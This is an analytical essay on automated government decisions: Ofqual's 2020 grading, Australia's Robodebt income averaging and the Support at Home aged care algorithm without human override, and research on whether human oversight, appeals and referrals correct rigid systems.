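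Ofqual had noted that wrongly low grades would have "far more significant consequences" than wrongly high ones, because students needed their results to move on to the next stage. It still prioritised keeping the distribution of grades broadly stable, and looked for smaller ways to be generous. The final A-level results were lower than the teachers' grades in 39.1% of cases, or about 281,000, and higher in 2.2%. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of results were within one grade of the teacher's, but a student could lose a university place by one grade.

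Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the overall level of adjustment was similar across socio-economic groups, although many critics assumed that the grading system had favoured the rich. The gap between teachers' grades and final results was larger for better-off students at A and A*, but larger for poorer students at lower grades.

Days after the results came out, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) announced that students would receive their teachers' grades instead of the calculated ones. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students ultimately received the higher of the two. At least 13.9% of A-level grades were therefore A*. One serious reason Ofqual had wanted to avoid this was that students from 2019 and 2021 would compete with the 2020 group for places and jobs.

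FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco* reports that the regulator originally recommended socially distanced exams, and that its first advice to ministers was that adjusting the estimates fairly for everyone would be "challenging if not impossible". Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair* quotes Taylor's evidence to MPs that "a 'better' algorithm would not have made the outcomes significantly more acceptable". He was probably right. A more accurate model would have made fewer mistakes, but because the number of As was fixed, some students who might have earned one would still have missed out.

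### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a programme can go badly wrong without using prediction. The social services minister proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, to recover supposed benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year.

For example, a woman might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record would show 26,000 dollars for the year. Dividing that by 26 gives 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit is 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 150.

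| Dollars per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | 2,000 | 0 |
| Averaged income | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | not claimed | 125 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to 5,525 dollars. She seems to have hidden 13,000 dollars of earnings, even though every figure she reported and the total on her tax record were correct.

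A legislature could reasonably choose averaging for a housing benefit, to help people like the cleaner. The Australian scheme, however, used an annual average to estimate income in particular fortnights. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains in an article for Austaxpolicy that this effectively assumed many claimants had stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

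If officials measure such a scheme by how much debt it identifies, false debts count as successes until someone disproves them. The woman in the example would have to find old payslips to show that she owed nothing. If she could not, the 5,525 dollars would still look like a budget saving.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, notes that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016. But the government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that many tribunal decisions had gone against averaging by then.

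In August 2022, a new government set up a Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Its witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. In her preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls averaging "patently unreliable" as a way of determining entitlement without other evidence. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, says the government has accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

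### Remedies for a bad target

The most obvious remedy is to use several measures. If two scores each have an error with the same variance as need, and the errors are independent, averaging the scores halves the error variance. This raises the share of an apparent gain that is real from a half to two thirds, and averaging three such scores would raise it to three quarters.

But the gain disappears if the measures share an error. Medical costs and the number of doctor's appointments both understate the needs of people who have trouble seeing a doctor, so averaging them would not correct much of the error. Someone also has to decide how much each measure counts. The new target in the health study combined health with cost, and the weight given to each would determine which patients get a nurse.

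An agency can also constrain how it uses a target. For example, it could claim a debt for a fortnight only if it has evidence of what the person earned in that fortnight. This rule would have prevented the false debt of 5,525 dollars. A good constraint follows directly from the law and is easy to check.

Where the law sets no clear limit, a constraint may achieve much less. If Ofqual had ruled that no final grade could be more than one grade below the teacher's, it would have protected about 25,000 A-level grades, but roughly 256,000 others would still have fallen by one grade. If Ofqual had protected those as well, little of the stable distribution would have remained. Constraints also protect people only from foreseen harms.

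In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes that they instead design machines to satisfy human preferences, but to start out uncertain about what those preferences are and to treat people's behaviour as evidence of them. Such a machine has a reason to let people correct it, which a machine with a fixed objective lacks.

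Suppose a system estimates an 80% chance that refusing a claim serves the programme's purpose, for a gain of 1 unit, and a 20% chance that it does 3 units of harm. Refusing outright has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2. If an official who understands the purpose can stop the refusal when it would do harm, the expected value rises to 0.8. Referring the claim to the official is worthwhile as long as the referral itself reduces the expected value by less than 0.6 units. A system built to treat its target as certainly correct would calculate no benefit from referring anything.

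This works only if the official's judgement is better than the system's. People's behaviour can also be misleading evidence of what a law is for. If officials under pressure to save money refuse most difficult claims, a system that learns from them will treat refusal as the programme's purpose. Claimants and taxpayers may want different things, and making the software uncertain about its goal does not settle whose wishes should prevail. Russell's idea works better as a reason to build in referrals than as a way to discover the purpose of a benefit.

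Scheduled review would catch some unforeseen problems. A reviewer could compare the target with a fuller investigation of a few hundred cases, and check whether the model is predicting something else. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) concerns this second check. For example, critics have asked whether child welfare algorithms are just flagging families who have more contact with social services. Fraud is hard to measure too, because it depends on what the claimant intended. A model meant to find fraud may instead find people who make mistakes on long forms, and it would still look accurate when tested against a list of past overpayments.

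A review is useless if nobody has to act on it. The tribunals kept finding against averaging, but the scheme continued. The agency could commit in advance to stopping a system automatically if, for instance, investigators find that more than 5% of a random sample of its debts are false. This would shift the burden of proof from critics to the managers who want to restart the system.

The last option is not to predict at all. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) criticise using machine learning to predict people's futures and basing decisions about them on those predictions. They examine eight consequential examples and argue that the practice fails by its developers' own standards of accuracy, efficiency and fairness.

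They object that the measurable outcome used as a target often differs from the one that matters, and that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. They also argue that prediction itself is limited, because people's lives depend on events that no dataset contains and training data seldom match the people the system will be used on. Allowing people to contest decisions properly, they add, would use up much of the promised saving. They think these problems are hard to fix by redesigning a system, so developers should have to show that it will not do harm before anyone uses it.

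That is a reasonable burden to place on an agency that wants to cut off someone's income. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) similarly proposes questions for developers deciding whether to build a system at all. But an agency that gives up prediction still has to choose whom to help. If it has money for 20,000 households and 35,000 apply, it can use an income limit, a waiting list, a lottery or officials' judgement, all of which will miss some of the neediest people. The case against a model is strongest when one of these alternatives does nearly as well, and agencies seldom test that. A ban on prediction would also not have stopped Robodebt, because the scheme only did arithmetic on past income.

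### Can anyone inspect an official's target?

Supporters of automated decisions can reply that officials have bad targets too, and that these are harder to find. The head of the Dutch grants department used car ownership as a proxy for wealth when he refused to believe that a student with a car was poor. He probably never wrote this down, and a rejected student would have had little chance of discovering it. Manchanda and colleagues needed thousands of bail decisions to work out even roughly how the Texas magistrates made them.

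The health study is the best evidence for this reply. Because Obermeyer and colleagues could see what the program predicted, they could identify the cause of the bias, try other targets and measure the improvement. Working with the manufacturer, they then tested a new target that removed most of the bias, without having to persuade doctors to think differently. The doctors had done little to correct it. They could consider patients who scored above the 55th percentile for the extra care, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

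But an explicit target helps only people who can see it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that large-scale algorithms are typically proprietary, so outside researchers usually have to guess how they work. Ofqual was much more open. It consulted on its aims in May and June, and 89% of respondents agreed with them. But it did not publish the full description of its model until 13 August, the day students received their A-level results. By then it was too late to test how the method would treat an individual student, such as the fourth-best in a chemistry class.

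An unwritten target also has the advantage that an official can change it in the middle of a case. An official who normally looks for missed rent may meet the tenant who skips meals to pay hers, and realise that preventing missed rent was never the programme's purpose. The target in the agency's model stays the same unless somebody tells its designers about her. But another official may never realise that missed rent is the wrong target, and nobody would notice.

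A government may not correct a bad target even when it fully knows the target is bad. The fault in Robodebt can be explained with a single division by 26, and anyone with a few payslips could check it. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalls warning about it in 2017 and thinking, "they can't possibly have done that". The government kept raising debts this way for about two more years.

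## Australia's aged care assessment, where staff may not change the result

A few payslips could show that Robodebt was wrong, but it is much harder to tell whether Australia now gives older people the right amount of care at home. Since 1 November 2025, software has set the funding level for people who apply for ongoing help under the Support at Home programme. A trained assessor interviews each applicant but may not change the level, even if sure it is wrong. The government took that power away deliberately, for much the same reasons that supporters of fixed rules give.

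### From an interview to one of eight funding levels

The assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and social needs. The tool includes 11 established clinical tests for problems such as incontinence, depression and memory loss, and the assessor uses the ones that seem relevant. Officials told a Senate hearing around the beginning of April 2026 that a complex assessment can take up to three hours and that about 24% of assessments take place over the phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

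An algorithm then works out the funding level in three stages, according to staff guidance in *Dot points on override* (2026), internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. The first stage covers what the applicant can do for herself, and the second covers how well her existing help meets her needs. The third adds "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help. The algorithm then assigns her to one of eight levels or to a separate home support programme, or classifies her as ineligible for ongoing help.

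According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, level 1 funding is worth 10,731 Australian dollars a year and level 8 is worth 78,106. An error of one level raises or lowers a person's funding by between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year. A second algorithm sets each applicant's priority, which determines how long they wait for the money.

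Assessors can also write notes in free-text boxes, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials told the senators that including the notes would not be practical, and that they help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease walks across his living room easily in the morning, when his medication is working, but falls most nights. If the falls appear only in the notes, the assessor may suggest an evening visit, but the notes cannot get him the funding for it.

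*Aged care single assessment system*, from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), calls this a "rules-based algorithm". That is only partly true, because the third stage uses regression equations, which give each factor a weight estimated from data. The tool therefore combines coded rules with a predictive model, and its equations need a target to predict.

The best target for the formula would be the level of care that leads to good results for people with particular needs. The Hindustan Times article finds no public evidence that anyone established what that level is. Instead, experts used the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need. Combining many experts' estimates reduces random error, but if they all underestimated how much help a person with dementia needs at night, the formula repeats that mistake for everyone.

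The article also warns that errors in the 11 tests compound. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. That figure exaggerates the problem, since few people need every test and one slightly wrong score may not change the level. With three tests, all would be right for 86% of people.

### How assessors lost the power to override

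Assessors could override the result when the department first tested the tool. Development began in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which actors played older people. A three-month national trial began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the national trial to assess whether they were good enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside people's funding decisions. The review, which is among the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing papers, did not examine the model itself. The consultants said it was outside their scope to judge whether the system would perform "sufficiently well to remove the role of a human decision-maker". They thought it prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it determine anyone's funding, and they understood that the department would test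 the system substantially before deciding how much responsibility people should keep.

They also noted that assessors had used the depression test and the two incontinence tests in fewer than 3% of cases each, or about 660 people at most per test. This was probably because few people met the criteria for the tests, but it left little data on how depression and incontinence combine with other problems.

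Officials told the Senate hearing that the government decided to remove the override in the 2024–25 budget. However, Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override. The new assessment manual came out on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme started. It allowed assessors to use the override only to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care, and not to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4.

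The override button stayed in the software. If an assessor pressed it, the software prompted them for a reason, and the department planned to monitor such cases and contact the organisations responsible. The department also prepared answers to questions staff might ask, including how anyone could know that the algorithm would apply the correct outcome without assessors' clinical judgement. In response, it cited data from more than 22,000 assessments, although Taylor Fry had not considered that question when it reviewed them.

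The department said its legal basis was section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets the criteria for each level. In *Senate Speech* (Scarr, 2026), the opposition senator Paul Scarr objects that this section does not mention overriding the result, and that the ban appears in a user guide. The department could still be right, because a law that prescribes level 3 for a certain set of answers does not also have to forbid level 4. But Scarr sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and he said that nothing put before it had suggested a ban. The Rules also omitted the equations for the third stage, so a senator could not have worked out a constituent's level from the Rules alone.

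### Who makes the decision?

Officially, a person still makes the decision, as an "assessment delegate" approves each classification under the Aged Care Act. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, Julia Atkinson, a departmental official, called the role a "check and balance" on whether the assessor had filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the information accurately represented the person being assessed.

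The assessor has a real responsibility, but only for the accuracy of the form. If the form is accurate, she has done her job, and the delegate has to approve the resulting level even if it is absurd. Dutch student grants officers in the early 1980s were in a similar position, except that they could reject what the computer proposed. The assessor who knows the applicant's circumstances therefore cannot help her, and only people who have never met her could change the formula.

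### The department's case for consistency

Greg Pugh, another official, told the senators that "the old system wasn't working". He said people with similar clinical needs often received very different funding under the previous programme, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 about 20–25% of packages were approved at level 4, then the highest, but in some jurisdictions as many as 60% were.

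These are raw rates, and applicants in one place may be sicker than those in another. But only a very large difference in health would explain a gap of 35 percentage points or more, so the department had good reason to think that some people were getting a level 4 package because of their address.

Its other argument is weaker. Pugh said that some people had received more funding than they needed, citing 4 billion dollars left unspent in the old programme. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, has said this sum was incorrectly allocated. But people may leave money unspent because nobody is available to provide the care. In November 2026, an MP pointed out that the government had underspent by 1.4 billion dollars in the last financial year, and Rae blamed providers' limited capacity, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for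 Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Limited capacity could also explain some of the 4 billion.

The tool also makes only the calculation consistent. Two assessors may still record different answers for the same woman. One might ask whether she can shower by herself, and she says yes because she is proud, while the other might ask to see the bathroom. If most of the variation in the old system came from what assessors noticed, much of it will remain.

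### Reviews and complaints

An applicant who thinks her level is wrong has 28 days to ask the department for a review. By the time of the hearing, about 800 people had done so since November. The department had finalised 181 of these reviews and changed the decision in 24. By early June, Liao reports, requests had reached 989, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606. It had upheld 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Those outcomes total 541, which leaves 65 finalised reviews unexplained.

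| Reviews counted | Decisions changed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finalised by the hearing | 24 | 181 | 13% |
| All finalised by early June | 132 | 606 | 22% |
| Finalised between those dates | 108 | 425 | 25% |
| Upheld or changed by early June | 132 | 224 | 59% |

None of these percentages is the tool's error rate. The 13% includes any requests that the applicant withdrew or that the department could not consider, and those don't show whether the level was right. The 59% leaves them out, but it covers only people who disliked their result enough to ask for a review and complete it. Someone who received too much money would have no reason to ask, and someone with dementia and no family nearby might not be able to.

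The review figures are compatible with very different numbers of mistakes. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At the same pace, they would have completed about 117,000 in the first seven months of the new programme, and fewer than one person in a hundred would have asked for a review. If the algorithm assigned the wrong level in 10% of those 117,000 assessments, reviews had corrected about one mistake in 90 by early June. If it was wrong in only 0.2%, reviews had corrected more than half.

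Reviews may also miss the mistakes that matter most in this dispute. If a reviewer has to follow the same Rules, as the department's reading implies, she can correct a wrong answer on the form but cannot find that accurate answers led to the wrong level.

Other evidence shows that some results were bad, but not how many. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. According to HelloCare (2026), the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine called the tool "unsafe". Lynda Henderson, who helped design it, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, in which a family said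 their mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

### Repairs that left the ban in place

Rapidly progressing diseases were an early and obvious problem for the assessment, because an applicant's abilities on the day of the interview may be a poor guide to what she will need by the time the money arrives. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. Supporters of fixed rules prefer this kind of remedy, which changes the rule for everyone affected. But it took seven months, and people with other fast-moving conditions would need someone to campaign for them too.

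By late June the government was also letting assessors correct their entries. Until then, HelloCare says, fixing a data-entry mistake could mean a 90-day appeal. The change is sensible, but it tempts assessors to alter entries to get a different result. An assessor who thinks the man with Parkinson's disease deserves a higher level still cannot choose one and explain why, but she can go back and record that he is unable to walk safely, which is true at night. The department will then see an ordinary correction and won't learn that she disagreed with its formula.

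On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, sponsored jointly by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). According to Liao, it would let qualified assessors change the result when they judged it clinically wrong. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm had made a mistake.

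Aged Care Insite describes the override as applying when the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. If that is right, assessors could raise a level but not lower it, and overrides would only add to spending. Raising one in ten of the 390,000 people on ongoing packages by a single level would cost between about 207 and 780 million dollars a year, which is less than the 1.4 billion the government failed to spend. But raising someone's priority pushes others back in the queue, and more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June.

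The governing Labor Party opposed the bill. According to Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, Rae promised instead that the government would design its own form of human oversight. An escalation process followed, which would let assessors refer a complex case to the department when the result did not seem to match the person's needs. On 16 October the government announced a stronger review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

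### What the Ombudsman found

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

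The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people received a wrong one. In April, MND Australia, the motor neurone disease association, had warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry focused on complaints could fail to examine the algorithm itself. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* says that many of the outcomes were inappropriate, but the investigation cannot show that these were a large share of the total.

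Anderson's findings about the department's conduct are better supported. The department defended the tool by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and the more than 200,000 from 2024–25, which it said had informed changes to the algorithm. He replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also wrote that the department had failed to understand "key components of the legal framework it created", and perhaps still did not, which is plausible given the confusion over the override in October 2025.

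Anderson said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more transparent. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, because a statistician can easily check a regression equation, but only if she has it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, three weeks before the report came out, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce people's results.

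UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. Letting an unqualified assessor override the algorithm could make results worse. But the algorithm already relies on that assessor's answers, so forbidding overrides does not protect anyone from the assessor's mistakes.

In November the Senate committee examining Support at Home published an interim report with 19 recommendations. The committee urged the government to change the law so that a person can intervene during the assessment, which would be much quicker than a referral to the department. Labor's senators reserved their position, and the committee extended its inquiry until November 2027. The Senate's bill had evidently not become law when the interim report was published. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only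 aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the government is blocking the bill in the House of Representatives. A separate independent review of the funding and priority algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

### Testing the tool against the assessors

That review could find out whether assessors or the algorithm is right more often, but it would need data that complaints cannot provide. It could take a random sample of 2,000 applicants and ask each assessor to record her choice of level before seeing the algorithm's. A panel of experienced clinicians would then visit the same people and choose a level without knowing either result.

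Suppose the assessor and the algorithm disagree about 500 people, and the panel sides with the assessor on 260, the algorithm on 180 and neither on 60. If assessors overrode the algorithm in all 500 cases, they would correct 260 mistakes and introduce 180, a net gain of 80. If they overrode it only in the 150 cases where they were very confident, and the panel sided with them on 110 and with the algorithm on 30, the net gain would again be 80, but with only 30 new mistakes. The reviewers would therefore need to record how sure the assessors were, as well as how often they were right and how many dollars each error involved.

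To test the department's claim about consistency, two assessors would visit the same people separately. If the algorithm gave a person two different levels as often as the assessors themselves chose different levels, it would not have made results depend any less on the assessor.

The panel could be wrong too, so the reviewers should also track whether people fall, go into hospital, move to a nursing home or leave money unspent. People on high levels are already frailer than those on low levels, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Instead, where an assessor recommends a higher level than the algorithm does, a lottery could decide which of the two the person gets. Nobody in the lottery would be worse off than now, since everyone currently gets the algorithm's level.

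The review is too short to follow people for a year, but it has time to record when assessors disagree with a result. At the hearing in April, officials could not say how often delegates had challenged a result, although the software already had an override button and a box for the reason. The department could let assessors use the button and box to record the level they would have chosen, without changing anyone's funding.

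## Whether human override and appeal repair a rigid system

If the Australian Senate's bill becomes law, assessors will be able to change a funding level they think is clinically wrong. Many governments already rely on a similar safeguard, letting software apply a rule or a score and expecting a person to step in when the result looks wrong. Somebody has to notice the wrong results, and an agency can give that job to several different people.

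### Four routes to an exception

The official handling a case can override the system by replacing its result, or escalate the case to someone else who has the power to change the result. The person affected can appeal after receiving the decision. The software can also automatically refer unusual cases to an official before it decides them.

| Route | Who must notice the problem | Who does the work | Who is likely to be missed |
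|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The official handling the case | The same official | People whose official is rushed or trusts the software |
| Escalation | The official handling the case | That official, then a supervisor or specialist | People whose problem doesn't seem worth the paperwork |
| Appeal | The person affected | That person, then a reviewer | People who don't know the decision is wrong, or can't face a dispute |
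| Automatic referral | The designers, in advance | The official who receives the case | People whose cases look routine |

The cleaner's claim would be processed as routine, and nothing would trigger a referral to an official who could override or escalate it. She would have to appeal, which means working out and proving that the holiday pay caused the refusal, probably after her March rent is due.

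Offering all four routes helps less than it seems to if they all miss the same people. If a claimant can't explain her circumstances on a form, the software has nothing unusual to detect, the official has nothing to act on, and she is also unlikely to appeal.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Lawmakers often treat human involvement as what makes an algorithm acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers about risk assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

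Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. He draws on decades of research into automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. An official makes an error of omission if they never open the letter about the cleaner's holiday pay because the software didn't flag her claim, and an error of commission if they read the letter but refuse her claim because the software recommended it. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Police officers in London who were supposed to check a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

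People also reject good advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Oversight could still work despite either tendency if people intervened in the right cases, but *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

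Whether staff trust software too much or too little may depend on the task. According to De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, researchers have mostly studied excessive trust (automation bias) in tasks with a knowable answer, such as a medical diagnosis, and insufficient trust (algorithm aversion) in predictions about the future. An official can find out whether a payment was a one-off, so excessive trust is probably the bigger concern for benefits offices.

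Green thinks better design will help only to a limited extent. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes bad systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score if it may never change a sentence, and that if it may change one, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough. Oversight also shifts blame onto frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police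 chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would keep overrides but require agencies to prove that they work. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, considering how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, regardless of accuracy. If officials were to work alongside the algorithm, the agency would have to show that the combination improves decisions, through experiments first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. For cities, Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

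This would be a great improvement on assuming that oversight works, but it puts a heavy burden on an agency that wants to use an algorithm and none on one that leaves everything to officials, even though officials' decisions on disability benefits vary a good deal between similar applicants. Democratic approval is also weak protection for people whom most voters never meet. Robodebt, for example, was a budget measure of an elected government.

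Green's procedure also reviews whole systems, whereas the cleaner needs someone to correct one result. A housing benefit with a clear income limit seems to need little discretion, and tested software would apply the limit reliably. Green considers such decisions suitable for automation, perhaps with some human supervision, so the system could pass his review and still refuse her the benefit in March.

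### What officials do when they may depart from a score

Good field evidence on Green's first objection is scarce. *Man and machine* reports that more than half of the 22 observational studies in one meta-analysis had a serious risk of bias. Two large, much stronger studies, one of judges and one of social workers, reach opposite conclusions.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

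A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one, whatever her skill, because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss a court date or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her departures from the algorithm increased misconduct. But the judge jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The court assigned cases almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from differences between judges.

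On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, or about six people, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have improved their results by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money.

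Overrides can also favour some groups when decision-makers follow advice unevenly. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

These results support Green, but the judges worked in conditions that gave human judgement little chance to help. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges seldom asked the defendant anything. The law also gave them a narrow, measurable aim, so the researchers could fairly count extra misconduct as failure. An official who pays the cleaner is using a fact that the software didn't take into account, rather than trying to predict better than it does.

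Social workers in Colorado did much better. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial in child protection that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. They did not have to look at the score, but they did in at least 73% of cases, and they remained free to make their own decisions.

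Children in the households with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, but with it they got better at choosing which children to visit, and they did not simply pick those with high scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that with the score they no longer had to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

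Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favored the algorithm, the teams did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference could be due to chance. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families. Without the score, teams were far more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children. With the score, the gap nearly disappeared, but this result is uncertain because the agency's records identified only 170 of the children as Black.

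The trial is good evidence against the claim that people always make an algorithm's results worse. It is weaker evidence that they can correct a rigid system, because the tool gave the teams a score but no recommended decision to defer to. Staff also knew that the score left out the current allegation, which they had just heard read aloud.

Earlier research in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, examined something closer to a true override. The county's child welfare hotline began using a similar score in 2016 and labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory" investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from them.

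The county's records also show how hard it is to tell whether the algorithm or the workers using it are more accurate. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, had first calculated that the algorithm alone would be right for 51.0% of children and the workers using it for 46.5%. When the county supplied corrected data, the order reversed, with 48.4% for the algorithm and 50.4% for the workers.

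Their finding that workers reduced the racial disparity held up. The algorithm alone would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, while the workers investigated 50.2% and 43.1%. Fewer investigations overall would shrink the gap in percentage points anyway, but the ratio also fell. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the algorithm, and were 16% more likely under the workers.

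### What referral can catch

Even an excellent official can correct only the cases she sees. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and its software refers 2% of them to officials, who spend 30 minutes on each. That is 20,000 files and 10,000 hours of work a year. Fewer than six full-time officials, each working 150 hours a month, could do it, so an agency of this size should be able to afford a referral system.

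Now suppose that the rule gives the wrong result, judged by the purpose of the benefit, in 1% of decisions, and that referral finds half of these. Of these 10,000 real exceptions, 5,000 reach an official and 5,000 are issued as routine decisions. Referral is still far better than chance, since choosing 2% of files at random would find only 200 of them.

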